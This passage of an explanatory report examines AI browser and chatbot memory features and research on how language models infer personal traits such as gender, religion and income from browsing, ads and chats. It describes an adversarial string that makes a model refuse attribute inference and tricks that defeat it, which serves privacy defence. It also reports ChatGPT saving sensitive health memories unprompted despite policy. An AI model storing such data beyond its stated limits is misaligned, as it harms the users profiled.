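The table gives five memories that a model might write if the laptop's owner keeps browsing for a month and opens at least three pages on each of the five subjects, and if none of the titles contains a word on the first filter's lists. It also gives the most likely result for each memory under Mozilla's wording. The memories and results are predictions from the prompt, not test results.

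| Possible memory | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researches work visa extension | Removed | Nearly identical to one of Mozilla's examples |
| Studies for nursing licence exam | Kept | Occupation and study are not on the list |
| Plans December flights to Manila | Kept | The help page gives "Plans trips to Austin" as an ordinary memory |
| Compares fees for sending money abroad | Uncertain | Finance is on the list, but transfer fees are not |
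| Reads about sleeping after night shifts | Uncertain | It may or may not count as a health matter |

The filter would remove the one statement that names a visa. The remaining statements still suggest that the person is a nurse from abroad and, less certainly, from the Philippines. These inferences relate to both immigration status and ethnicity.

The illustrative figures for the nurse show roughly how much the filter helps. In the cautious calculation, the probability that the person is a foreign-trained nurse was 66%. It falls to 49% if the filter removes the visa page, and to 19% if it also removes the sleep memory. For someone near a hospital that recruits abroad, the same two steps lower the probability only from 95% to 91% and then to 71%. How much the filter helps therefore depends on the base rate, which the filter doesn't take into account.

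This argument rests on the design, and nobody has measured how often the problem occurs. The risk may also be limited, because the assistant receives at most five memories per message, and only those related to it, so a question about flights may never bring up the exam. No stored statement contains the sensitive conclusion, so a model would have to draw it again when writing a reply, or a person would have to draw it when reading the list.

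Mozilla could have the filter check the list as a whole, but almost any collection of true details narrows down who someone is. A filter strict enough to hide the nurse's identity would probably have to remove the exam or the flights, and those memories are the most useful to someone who wants help with an exam or a flight.

### What Firefox stores

Firefox saves the remaining memories in a compressed but unencrypted file called memories.json.lz4, in the user's Firefox profile folder. The March code stores eight fields for each memory: an identifier, the statement, a category, an intent, the reasoning, the score, the time of the last update and whether the memory has been deleted. The model must quote at least three records to justify a memory, but Firefox does not save the quotations. Someone who finds "Studies for nursing licence exam" in the file can therefore read the model's explanation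 but cannot trace the statement to the pages behind it.

People can see their memories in Firefox's settings and delete them one by one or all at once. If the flatmates all use the same Firefox profile on their shared laptop, anyone using it can read the memories.

According to the help page, users could not ask the assistant to create a memory, so the recruiter could delete "Studies for nursing licence exam" but could not replace it with "Recruits nurses". The November 2026 version of Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* refers to people asking Smart Window to remember things about them, so this may have changed.

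A deleted memory could also return. The March code has two kinds of deletion. One hides a memory but leaves it in the file, so the memory stays hidden if the model later writes exactly the same statement with the same labels. The other erases the memory, and Mozilla intends it for people who no longer want a memory stored. Erasing is better for privacy, but it leaves Firefox with no record that the person rejected the statement. If the recruiter keeps opening licensing pages, the next run can produce the same memory.

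### The redesign

By June 2026 Mozilla had stopped treating browsing and chat as separate sources. In the new code, Firefox places page visits, searches and chat messages on a single timeline and divides it into sessions by the same two limits, 15 minutes and two hours. Mozilla tests that Firefox puts a chat message sent between two page visits in the same session as both visits.

The new design could improve inferences. If the recruiter opens the practice questions and a minute later asks the assistant to draft a welcome letter for new nurses, the model receives the request together with the page it explains. Under the old design, a run on browsing history included only the titles. The new design also mixes disclosed and observed data earlier, which makes it harder to tell whether a memory is based on something the user said or something they opened.

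Mozilla's directory listing of 3 December 2026 still shows this design. Mozilla describes a simple gate that drops sessions with nothing to extract, then a model that writes memories from batches of sessions, and a single filter that removes memories that are sensitive, too generic or too short-lived. The detector for identifiers has grown to nearly three times its April size and now recognises French and British identity numbers. The component that looked for changes in habits is gone. Firefox checks every two minutes whether enough new pages or messages have accumulated, and waits for a set period between runs.

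The largest change for the people described is that memories now expire. The March store gave them no expiry date, but the December listing describes regular maintenance that deletes memories as they age and decay, even without new activity to learn from. According to the privacy notice, memories expire after a limited period unless later activity shows they are still relevant.

Expiry will remove a memory of a finished trip more reliably than a mistaken memory of someone's occupation. The recruiter will keep visiting licensing pages for work, and each visit may renew the mistaken memory.

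Firefox's new memory store records each memory's sources and calculates its strength partly from them, but memories written before 30 March 2026 had no source field. In summer 2026 the Mozilla developer cdipersio reported, in *Memories in v1 schema pre-source field do not convert to v2*, that one of these old entries could stop Firefox from loading any memories. Mozilla fixed the fault in Firefox 154 and 155. The file attached for testing held one memory, "Plans Firefox AI features and strategy". The memory may be made up, but it comes close to stating someone's job, a kind of characteristic that Mozilla's list of sensitive topics does not include.

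### Clearing the history

According to Mozilla's help page in May 2026, deleting browsing history and chats does not delete Firefox's memories, because the browser stores memories separately.

The March store could hardly have worked differently, because Firefox had discarded the evidence connecting each memory to the pages behind it. Mozilla did link history to chats. In January, the developer Gijs wrote in *Add "chats" to language for history deletion in clear recent history UI* that deleting history for a given period would also delete the chats from that period. The change arrived in Firefox 150. Its description, in omarg's *Update Clear browsing data and cookies to clear Chat Conversations*, covers conversations and does not mention memories.

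The June code provides part of a link. Each session now carries identifiers for its pages and conversations. According to a comment in the file, they are there "so a revocation hook can match" them when the user deletes history or a conversation. Such a hook would be code that runs on deletion and withdraws whatever depended on the deleted material, but the file does not contain one.

Building one would still require some decisions, such as what to do with a memory when the user deletes two of the five pages it is based on. The identifiers in that file also belong to a whole session, so unless a later step narrows them down, Firefox might delete a memory because the user deleted one unrelated page from the same session, or it might keep the memory to be safe.

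When Mozilla published its November privacy notice, the hook was still only a stated purpose in the code. The notice lists deletion in the settings and expiry as the ways a memory is removed, and doesn't include clearing the history. It also says that deleting a page from the history keeps the assistant from looking that page up, which a reader could easily mistake for a promise about memories. The help page's answer, that clearing the history leaves the memories in place, is therefore the one to rely on. By contrast, deleting web history in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also deletes the associated memories.

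If the nurse clears Firefox's history before lending the laptop to a flatmate, the memory "Plans December flights to Manila" will stay in the settings, where the flatmate can read it until it expires.

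## How accurate the inferences are

Mozilla caps the score of a memory based on recent browsing at 1 out of 5. Whether so little trust is justified depends on how often such memories are true, which researchers can test by comparing inferences with what people report about themselves. They have made such comparisons for almost twenty years, but seldom with both language models and page visits.

Reported accuracy percentages are easy to misread. If 82 of every 100 people in a test are men, a program that always answers "male" will be right 82% of the time without reading anything. An inference should at least beat this *constant guess*, but several published results barely beat it or fall short of it.

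### Predictions before language models

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2007), in *Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior*, made an early attempt to predict gender and age from web browsing. They took users whose age and gender they knew and trained a model to estimate whether each page tended to attract men or women, and older or younger readers. They then predicted other users' age and gender from the pages those users had opened.

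Goel, Hofman and Sirer (2012), in *Who Does What on the Web*, studied the browsing histories of 250,000 anonymous people whose age, sex, race, education and income were known. They found that browsing was a strong signal even for ethnicity and household income. Their predictions of sex reached an AUC of 0.84, which means the model had an 84% chance of correctly ranking a man and a woman picked at random, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, that corresponds to a right answer for roughly three people in four.

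The best-known result of this period is from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who reported in 2013 that their model could use Facebook Likes to tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This figure is also an AUC, so it means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It is not the chance that a given prediction is right. A model with that AUC, adjusted to err equally often on both groups, would classify roughly 80% of each correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it would flag 40 of the 50 as gay, along with 190 of the other 950, so 17% of the men it flagged would be gay.

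Commercial profiles could be much less accurate. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 data brokers, companies that often use browsing records to build the profiles they sell to advertisers. Choosing people by segment found the right kind of person 0% to 77% more often than choosing at random, depending on the attribute.

In 2023, Staab and colleagues drew attention to language models by testing what they could infer from people's Reddit posts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that the models were up to 85% accurate on traits such as location, gender and income. People write about themselves on Reddit, so a browsing trace will usually contain less personal information. Staab and colleagues did not release their data, for privacy reasons, so nobody else can rerun the test. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute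 Inference Attack in LLMs* includes a rebuilt version with newly collected posts, on which GPT-4o was right 78.6% of the time and Llama 2, a small, older model, 44.3%. Every score in that version is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests it involved only about 70 answers.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only a username on X and let them look up the public profile. The models did the browsing themselves and were not given the person's browsing history. The researchers call the predictions for 1,384 survey participants reasonably accurate, but warn of possible gender and political biases against accounts with little activity, where models probably rely most on their assumptions.

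### 891 people and the advertisements they saw

Chen and colleagues tested a model on the advertisements people saw rather than on what they wrote. Volunteers for the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project, installed a browser plugin that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. They also answered a questionnaire about themselves, which provided the correct answers for checking the model's inferences. Chen and colleagues used data from 2021 to 2023 and dropped people with too few records, which left 891 people and 63,864 sessions. A new session began when more than 389 seconds passed between two advertisements, and the average session contained seven advertisements.

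Gemini 2.0 Flash first turned each advertisement into text, and human checkers found 99 of 100 sampled captions correct. Chen and colleagues then scored the model's guesses about people, both for a single session and for a whole history.

#### One session

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the model got gender right 59.1% of the time from a single session, party preference 35.1% and education 42.7%. If the sessions came from the same mix of people as the sample, answering "male", "Labor" and "bachelor's degree" every time would have scored 63.5%, 37.1% and 42.0%. The researchers conclude that short windows are enough for useful profiling because single-session results beat random guessing on all six attributes, but random guessing is a weak baseline because it gives every answer the same chance, however rare.

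The model's age guesses were off by 1.64 brackets on average, no better than always guessing the middle bracket, 45 to 54, which would be off by 1.63. The model clearly beat the baseline only on employment, with 48.4% against 41.9%. The comparison is rough, because heavy Facebook users contributed more sessions than others. Still, the model seems able to infer very little about a person from seven advertisements.

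For 100 of the sessions, six people guessed the same attributes as the models. On average they got gender right 73.7% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the people on education (51% against 33.7%) and employment (53% against 37.8%). On political party, the people averaged 25% and the six models scored between 25% and 32%. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 sessions to match the make-up of the volunteers, so always guessing Labor would have scored about 37%, higher than any of the models.

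The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The people saw pictures of the advertisements, while the models read text prepared in the first stage. With only 100 sessions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

All of these models are now more than a year old, and stronger ones might do better, though the 100 sessions suggest the gains would be uneven. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, accuracy rose by 16 points on gender, stayed within a point on education and fell on party. A better model can infer more from the same evidence, but it can't infer a voting preference if the seven advertisements it sees contain no evidence of one.

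The model's clearest advantage was its price. Chen and colleagues estimated that it cost 18 cents per 100 sessions, compared with $40 if a person did the work. At that rate, running it on the whole dataset would cost about $114, so someone could afford to make guesses about everyone, even if the guesses were weak.

#### A whole history

Combining all of a person's sessions, 72 on average, made the inferences considerably more accurate. Chen and colleagues compared these results with making the same guess for everyone, based on Australian census and election data. The third column below gives a harder test, always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers, which can be calculated from the sample's published make-up.

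| Attribute (number of possible answers) | Constant guess, national data | Constant guess, this sample | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| Age (7) | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Income (12) | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.1% |
| Education (3) | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Employment (3) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Party (5) | 3.1% | 37.1% | 39.9% |

The national figures were a poor fit for these volunteers. The national guess for gender was "female", but most of the volunteers were men. The national guess for party was right only 3% of the time, which matches the share of volunteers who preferred the Liberal–National Coalition (28 of 891), so beating it is a small achievement.

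The model was more accurate than always guessing the sample's most common answer, by 11 percentage points for gender, five for employment and about three each for education and party. The three-point gains could be partly chance. On income, the model was right less often than this constant guess, but its average error was slightly smaller, at 2.73 brackets compared with 3.07 for always guessing the middle bracket.

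Age is the clear success. The model was right twice as often as giving the same answer for everyone would be, and its average error was 0.85 of an age bracket, about half the error from always guessing the middle bracket. Most brackets span ten years.

The model deserves some credit for reaching these figures without being given the make-up of the sample, which someone outside the study would not have either. But guessing the same answer for everyone reveals nothing about any individual, so the privacy risk here depends on how much the model infers about each person beyond that guess.

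The model's gender errors were also mostly men labelled as women, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Chen and colleagues report a second measure, F1, which combines, for each gender, the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of people of that gender it identified. Averaged over men and women, F1 was 74.87%, almost identical to the accuracy of 74.88%. Because the group had many more men than women, the two figures could be this close only if the model identified nearly every woman and labelled about four in ten men as women. An answer of "male" was therefore almost always right, while "female" was right only about six times in ten.

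Facebook chose the advertisements to suit each person, so they also reflect what it already knew. It asks new users for their date of birth and gender, the two attributes on which the model gained most. Some of what the model appears to infer may therefore be information that users gave Facebook, passed on through its choice of advertisements. However, a browsing trace could be more revealing than a list of advertisements, because people choose the pages they open.

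### Tests on people's own histories

A direct test would give a language model the titles of pages that real people opened and compare its conclusions with what those people say about themselves. Few such tests had been published as of 2026.

The obstacle is partly the data. The public dataset that Elsaghbini and colleagues used lists only the sites people visited, without page addresses or content, and they used its demographic details as an input rather than trying to predict them. *Exposed* (2025), a study of online tracking, used a month of browsing from 1,134 American adults who had agreed to share it. They made over six million visits and closely resemble the US population in age, gender, race and education. They would be an excellent group for a test, but the software that collected the data removes the identifying part of each address. A Google search is recorded without the search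 terms, and the visa page in the invented week would appear as a visit to a government site.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by simulating the browsing. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), a language model plays one of fifteen characters while a second program operates a real browser, and the researchers try to identify the character from the encrypted traffic. This produced about 800,000 labelled samples without using anyone's private data. But identifying a nurse in this data means recognising the model's portrayal of one, and real nurses may browse differently.

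*PersonaTrail* (2026) tests inferred interests. Its browsing trails express each preference through repeated clicks and searches, which a model must infer from the whole history. The researchers also check whether simply picking the most frequent choice would do as well. That check is worth copying because it is the equivalent of a constant guess for one person's habits. They also found that agents can fail at a task even with adequate information about a person's preferences. When an agent with a summary of those preferences failed, the summary had been adequate in 62% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

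#### Searches and viewing in India

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It mostly studies the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. But 212 of the Indian participants also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. Searches are part of a browsing trace, and a list of watched videos is fairly similar to a list of opened pages.

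Llama 3.3, an open model, read each participant's browsing history and guessed six attributes that the participant had reported in a survey. The table shows the average F1 scores, in which larger groups count for more.

| Attribute | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
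| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Monthly income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Age bracket | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The model scored 0.90 for gender, but 174 of the 212 people were men, so always guessing "male" would be right for 82% of them. When it read Google searches, the model was right for about 91%, but it still misclassified 15 of the 38 women as men.

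The model did not infer the right age bracket for any of the 18 people aged 45 or over, whichever of the four sources it used. Overall, it put about 45% of people in the right bracket from their Google searches and about 40% from the videos they watched. Answering "18 to 24" for everyone would have been right for 39% of people.

Religion is the most worrying row in the table, because it is special category data and YouTube searches predicted it well. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the 212 people had the same mix, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, level with the results from chats and watched videos. The 0.83 from YouTube searches would then be a real improvement. Zaman and Garimella attribute that score to people searching for particular prayers, rituals and scriptures by name. Such searches are much better evidence than the Manila flights that led to "Catholic" in the invented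 week. Even without religious searches, the model could use clues such as Urdu or Hindi script and a taste for Pakistani or Indian dramas.

The model made two kinds of errors when inferring income from searches. It tended to place rich people in a middle bracket because they also look up ordinary things. It overestimated the incomes of students and people on low incomes who looked up expensive products and business registration, because a search shows what someone wanted to know about rather than what they earn.

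Watched videos gave the lowest score for every attribute except religion. Zaman and Garimella attribute this to passive viewing and to households sharing an account. If the same holds for web browsing, a person's searches will reveal more about them than the pages they visit, and laptops shared by flatmates will be a common source of error. One study of 212 people isn't enough to establish this. The participants came from a paid crowd-work site and were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most Indians, which the researchers think may have made them easier to profile.

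#### More history and uneven errors

Zaman and Garimella tested how accuracy changed as the model saw more of each person's ChatGPT history, using the full group. They first removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or family role, so the model had to infer these traits. It got gender right 72.8% of the time from the first 5% of a history and 76.1% from all of it, while always guessing the same gender would have been right 65.9% of the time. Accuracy on country rose much more, from 58.6% to 81.1%, but for Brazilians it fell from 94% after a quarter of the history to 81% at the end.

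The researchers stress that the model can often identify someone within the first twentieth of their browsing history. They measure the earliest point from which the model's answer is correct and stays correct. This measure leaves out everyone the model got wrong, and an outsider who doesn't know the right answer couldn't tell when the model had reached that point.

The model also took 165 of 360 women for men, but only 56 of 697 men for women. In explaining its guesses, it cited technical subjects such as programming and finance. It recognised 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones, many of whom it placed in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English about technical work. In the advertising study, another model labelled many men as women. The direction of the gender bias therefore depends on the model and the kind of record, and it is unknown which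 way a model would err when given page titles.

### The traffic of a research agent

People now also delegate browsing to research agents, programs that use a language model to plan searches, open pages and write a report on a question. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider or a company network could learn about the user from the sites such an agent contacts, without seeing the pages or the question.

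The traces come from an agent that visited 70 to 140 sites to answer a single question, many more than most people would open. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone's own browsing reveals, but they matter for anyone who runs an agent at home because it seems private.

In the first experiment, a model saw five examples of site lists paired with the requests behind them, then tried to reconstruct the requests behind 20 new lists. GPT-4 graded each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.77 for having the same goal as the original request, 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, and 0.52 for having the same subject. A separate grader, asked only how similar the two requests were, gave 0.42. The researchers summarise this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. That figure is a grade for similarity on the two highest-scoring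 measures, not the share of requests recovered.

The observer often learned what kind of question someone had asked, but less often its exact subject. When the model received full page addresses instead of site names, the overall similarity grade rose from 0.42 to 0.60. This matters for browser histories, which contain full addresses and usually page titles. Adding the timing of the visits made no consistent difference.

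In the second experiment, Jeong and colleagues invented people with 32 traits each and had GPT-4o write a week of requests for each person that reflected five of those traits, openly or indirectly. A model then guessed all 32 traits from the resulting traffic. It scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 traits for most people and on 19 for the most exposed. With three sessions instead of seven, it usually scored above 0.7 on six to ten.

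These scores have the same weakness as the results for advertisements. The best were 0.98 for health insurance, 0.90 for veteran status and 0.88 for employment status. More than nine in ten American adults have health insurance, and about 94% are not veterans. If the invented people resembled American adults, always guessing the most common answer would score about as well on both traits. The researchers also treat scores above 0.5 as a sign of moderate exposure for traits that the requests never used. But some traits were scored on five-point scales, where always choosing the middle can never score below 0.5. The scores for employment, religion (0.73 to 0.77) and political views (0.66 to 0.70) are harder to explain this way, though interpreting them fairly would still require knowing what a constant guess would score.

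### Measured defences

One of two defences Jeong and colleagues tested was to have the agent run decoy requests at the same time as the real one. One decoy lowered the grade for how well the inferred goal matched the real one from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. Shuffling the real and decoy sites together was intended as a stronger defence but worked less well, with a grade of 0.65 for five decoys. Decoys in the style of a person with different characteristics reduced the median score by 24% for occupational traits and 8% for demographic traits, but did not reduce it for behavioural traits.

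The second defence was to let the agent contact fewer sites. When it contacted a tenth as many, the grade for a matching goal fell to 0.61 and the overall similarity grade roughly halved, while a model rated the finished reports as good as before (8.54 against 8.55). With only 2% of the sites, the reports' rating dropped to 7.65. Most of the visits had helped the observer while adding almost nothing to the answer. The researchers regard both defences as partial and recommend hiding the traffic with a VPN or an anonymity network. However, the company that runs a VPN can see which sites the agent contacts, and the researchers list VPN providers among the possible observers.

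*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* reports the most detailed measurements of a defence for written comments. The defence combines two methods. In the first, one model finds the words that reveal a personal attribute and another rewrites them in more general terms. In the second, software adds a specially chosen string of text to the comment, which makes a model refuse to guess the attribute.

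Using the rewriting and the string together reduced accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires access to the target model's internal probabilities, so only the rewriting could be used with closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. It reduced their accuracy from roughly 57–79% to 24–42%, depending on the model and the data.

Rewriting worked very well for some attributes and poorly for others. With Llama 2, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% on location and from 84% to 15% on place of birth, but only from 51% to 41% on income. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to chance and about as low as rewriting can be expected to take it. Even without evidence, a model will often guess correctly when an attribute has only a few possible values.

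The string that triggers refusals is stronger but easier to defeat. The researchers also tested what happens when the person making the inference expects the trick. Dropping the last few characters of the comment raised one Llama 2 model's accuracy from under 2% to 27%, and having GPT-4o remove strange-looking text raised a Llama 3.1 model's from zero to 34%. Both figures are still well below the 54% and 57% that the models reached with no defence. Someone who gets a refusal can also still guess. When the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess, the success rate with both methods was 13% to 16%, compared with near zero in their main results.

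None of this transfers easily to a browsing trace, because people can rewrite their own comments but not the page titles that websites write. The nearest equivalents are adding decoy visits, which might work on a person's trace as they did on an agent's, and removing entries before a model sees them, as Firefox does with its word lists. Mozilla could test its filter in the same way, by comparing how well a model infers sensitive attributes from the full history, the filtered history and the stored memories.

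Under these tests, a defence also succeeds if the model guesses wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a James Bond fan describes himself in a comment as "a bloke in Montreal". The rewriting changes this to "a person in a city", and the model's guess changes from male to female. A system that stored the new guess would record his gender incorrectly.

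## What AI browsers and assistants keep and show

A wrong guess about someone does little harm if the system discards it when the browser closes. If a company stores it, the guess can affect later answers, be passed to other companies or influence which ads the person sees. Unlike Mozilla, most companies do not publish the code that handles these guesses, so the evidence about their products comes from researchers who study them from outside and from the companies' own help pages.

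### Ten assistants inside Chrome

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular AI assistants available as Chrome extensions. The extensions had nearly 11 million installations in total, four million of them for Sider. Two of them, Copilot and Perplexity, share names with better-known products, but the audit does not cover Microsoft's Edge browser or Perplexity's Comet browser.

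An extension can read the pages its user opens, including pages behind a login. To see what data the assistants sent out, the researchers routed Chrome through a program that decrypts and records all its traffic. They visited 20 websites with each assistant. Ten were public, such as a news site and an online shop. The other ten, including a health portal, an email inbox and a bank, showed private information from the researchers' own accounts. On each site they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then asked it a question about the page.

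Nine of the ten assistants sent the request to their maker's server, while ChatGPT for Google sent it straight to OpenAI. None appeared to report ordinary scrolling, clicking or navigation, but Sider and Copilot responded automatically to every Google search.

Once someone used an assistant, it often collected far more data than it needed to answer the question. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, although its listing in Chrome's store included the sentence "we do not collect or sell userdata". Merlin also collected what the researchers had typed into forms, including a social security number on a tax refund page. Several assistants sent medical records from the health portal to their makers and could then answer questions about the records. Vekaria and colleagues call this a clear violation of US health and education privacy law, but that is doubtful because those laws mainly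 bind hospitals, insurers and schools, and here the patient had installed the software.

Two assistants had stronger privacy protections. Perplexity's extension still sent the page's address to the company, but nothing else. The company's server then fetched the page without the user's login, so it could not read private accounts. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site.

Some data also went to other companies. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics firm. Merlin sent the text of users' questions and user identifiers to Google Analytics. TinaMind sent identifiers to a different Google address, where Google could link them to the cookies of someone signed in to its services. The researchers point out that companies could use such data to target advertisements, but their recordings don't show what anyone did with the data after it left the browser.

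### Testing the assistants for a profile

In the second half of the audit, the researchers invented a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who loves horse sports. They gave each assistant evidence about him and then asked five yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I rich?" They ran each test three times and kept the majority answer.

The researchers gave the evidence in three ways. In the "search" test, they typed it into Google or the assistant's chat. In the "browse" test, they opened ten web pages, two for each attribute, such as a site selling classic cars to suggest wealth. In the "summarise" test, they opened the same pages and asked the assistant to summarise each one. A control test included no evidence. The table lists the attributes for which each assistant answered yes.

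| Assistant | No evidence | Typed statements | Pages opened | Pages summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | Age, interests | All five | Age, interests | Location, interests |
| Monica | Age, interests | All five | Age, interests | Age, interests |
| ChatGPT for Google | None | All five | None | None |
| Copilot | None | All five | None | Location, interests |
| Harpa | None | All five | None | None |
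| Merlin | None | All five | Interests | Interests |
| MaxAI | None | All but gender | Age, interests | None |
| Wiseone | None | All but gender | None | None |
| Perplexity | None | None | None | None |
| TinaMind | None | None | None | None |

Vekaria and colleagues conclude that several assistants infer attributes such as age, gender and income. But the typed statements included "I live in Beverly Hills", a full date of birth and a claim to own a $100 million mansion. An assistant that repeats these details is remembering what it was told, not inferring it. When the evidence came from pages, no assistant answered yes on gender or wealth. Only MaxAI and Merlin gave more yes answers once the pages were open than in the control.

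Even those answers are hard to interpret. The correct answer to every question was yes, so an assistant that always agreed would have scored perfectly. Monica and Sider answered yes to the questions about age and interests with no evidence, perhaps because they used the questions themselves as clues. The two pages about horses were also last on the researchers' list. If the researchers opened the pages in that order, a horse-racing calendar may still have been open when the questions began, and an assistant could have answered from that tab.

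The researchers also asked each assistant to suggest three holiday activities, and counted any horse-related suggestion as personalisation. After the browsing test, Wiseone answered no to all five questions but still suggested a horse-related activity. The researchers had just asked it "Do I like Equestrian Sports?" in the same chat, which may have prompted the suggestion. The control does not rule this out, because there the researchers asked each question in a new tab.

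The evidence that assistants carry information from one tab to another is stronger. ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider still used the typed statements in a new tab, while Harpa lost them. Harpa and Copilot also kept the user's whole chat history in the browser and resent it with every new question.

The audit is therefore good evidence that private pages reach these companies, but only weak evidence that the assistants turned browsing into a profile. It also tested software from about two years ago, when the most common default model was GPT-4o mini. A current model could infer much more from the same pages. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' account of the work, suggests that developers should avoid collecting pages with words such as "cancer" or "health". Firefox's word lists work similarly, and both approaches risk blocking horoscopes by mistake.

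### What ChatGPT saved from conversations

Stored statements are easier to study when users can export them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who requested copies of their data under EU law and donated them. The study covers chats, not browsing. ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool that left a fixed phrase in the exported record, so the researchers could find each memory and the message that led to it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

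In October 2026 the study reached a much wider audience. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) includes a post on X claiming that ChatGPT secretly writes a psychological profile of every user, but the study's four best-known figures support a weaker claim.

ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without being asked. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and traced only 84 memories to them. The true share may be a little lower, since the phrases they list are all English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unprompted.

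GPT-4o labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data, and its labels agreed with human checkers 74% of the time. That figure seems low under EU law, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, because every memory belonged to someone's account. It probably reflects memories with an obvious identifier, such as a name, or details of someone's economic or social life. The share with special category data, 7%, is more informative. More than half of the participants had at least one such memory, usually about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

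The third figure, that 52% of memories contained psychological information, depends on a broad definition. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which could be any preference, wish or goal. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all memories.

Dash and colleagues also report that, on average, 84% of a memory's words appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. They describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote, but common words will match almost any history. The figure fell to 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it.

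Their second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. By these ratings, about a quarter of the memories went beyond what the person had said. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not see.

In one case, ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana" after a person asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana." The guess is reasonable but weakly supported, because the person could have been making a playlist for a friend.

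The researchers also built a tool that rewrites a question to remove personal information before ChatGPT receives it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented ChatGPT from attributing sensitive information to the user. But the rewritten question closely resembles a web search, and a system that infers musical taste from a request for bands could also infer a cannabis habit from this question.

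### Memories written in the background

The memories in that study came from a system that OpenAI now calls legacy. ChatGPT saved them one at a time during a conversation, and users could read them as a list. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes the replacement, in which a background process reads many conversations and combines them into one continually changing account of the user. An early version of the replacement had supplemented the saved list since April 2025.

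The new design handles intents better. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The older system might have kept the plan indefinitely, and OpenAI shows an outdated memory leading ChatGPT to suggest takeaways in Singapore to someone who has gone home.

OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. None of these tests checks whether an inferred statement was true. That is a significant gap, because inferences can be hard to recognise. In one OpenAI demonstration, a traveller likes wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The sample reply recommends restaurants with reservations over food halls because "you dislike cramped solo seating". The reply does not show whether the traveller said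 this in another chat or the model inferred it from the preference for quiet dinners.

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT can also list sources below a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply. ChatGPT may therefore have inferred a user's nationality even if the summary does not mention it.

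ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to a fact less often but does not delete the source. Deleting a chat can leave a separate saved memory in place. To remove a saved fact completely, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, which may include files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Memory affects web searches as well as replies. When ChatGPT runs a search for a user, it can add a remembered detail, such as a diet or a location, so an inference can become part of a query that the person never typed.

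### Atlas, the browser that OpenAI withdrew

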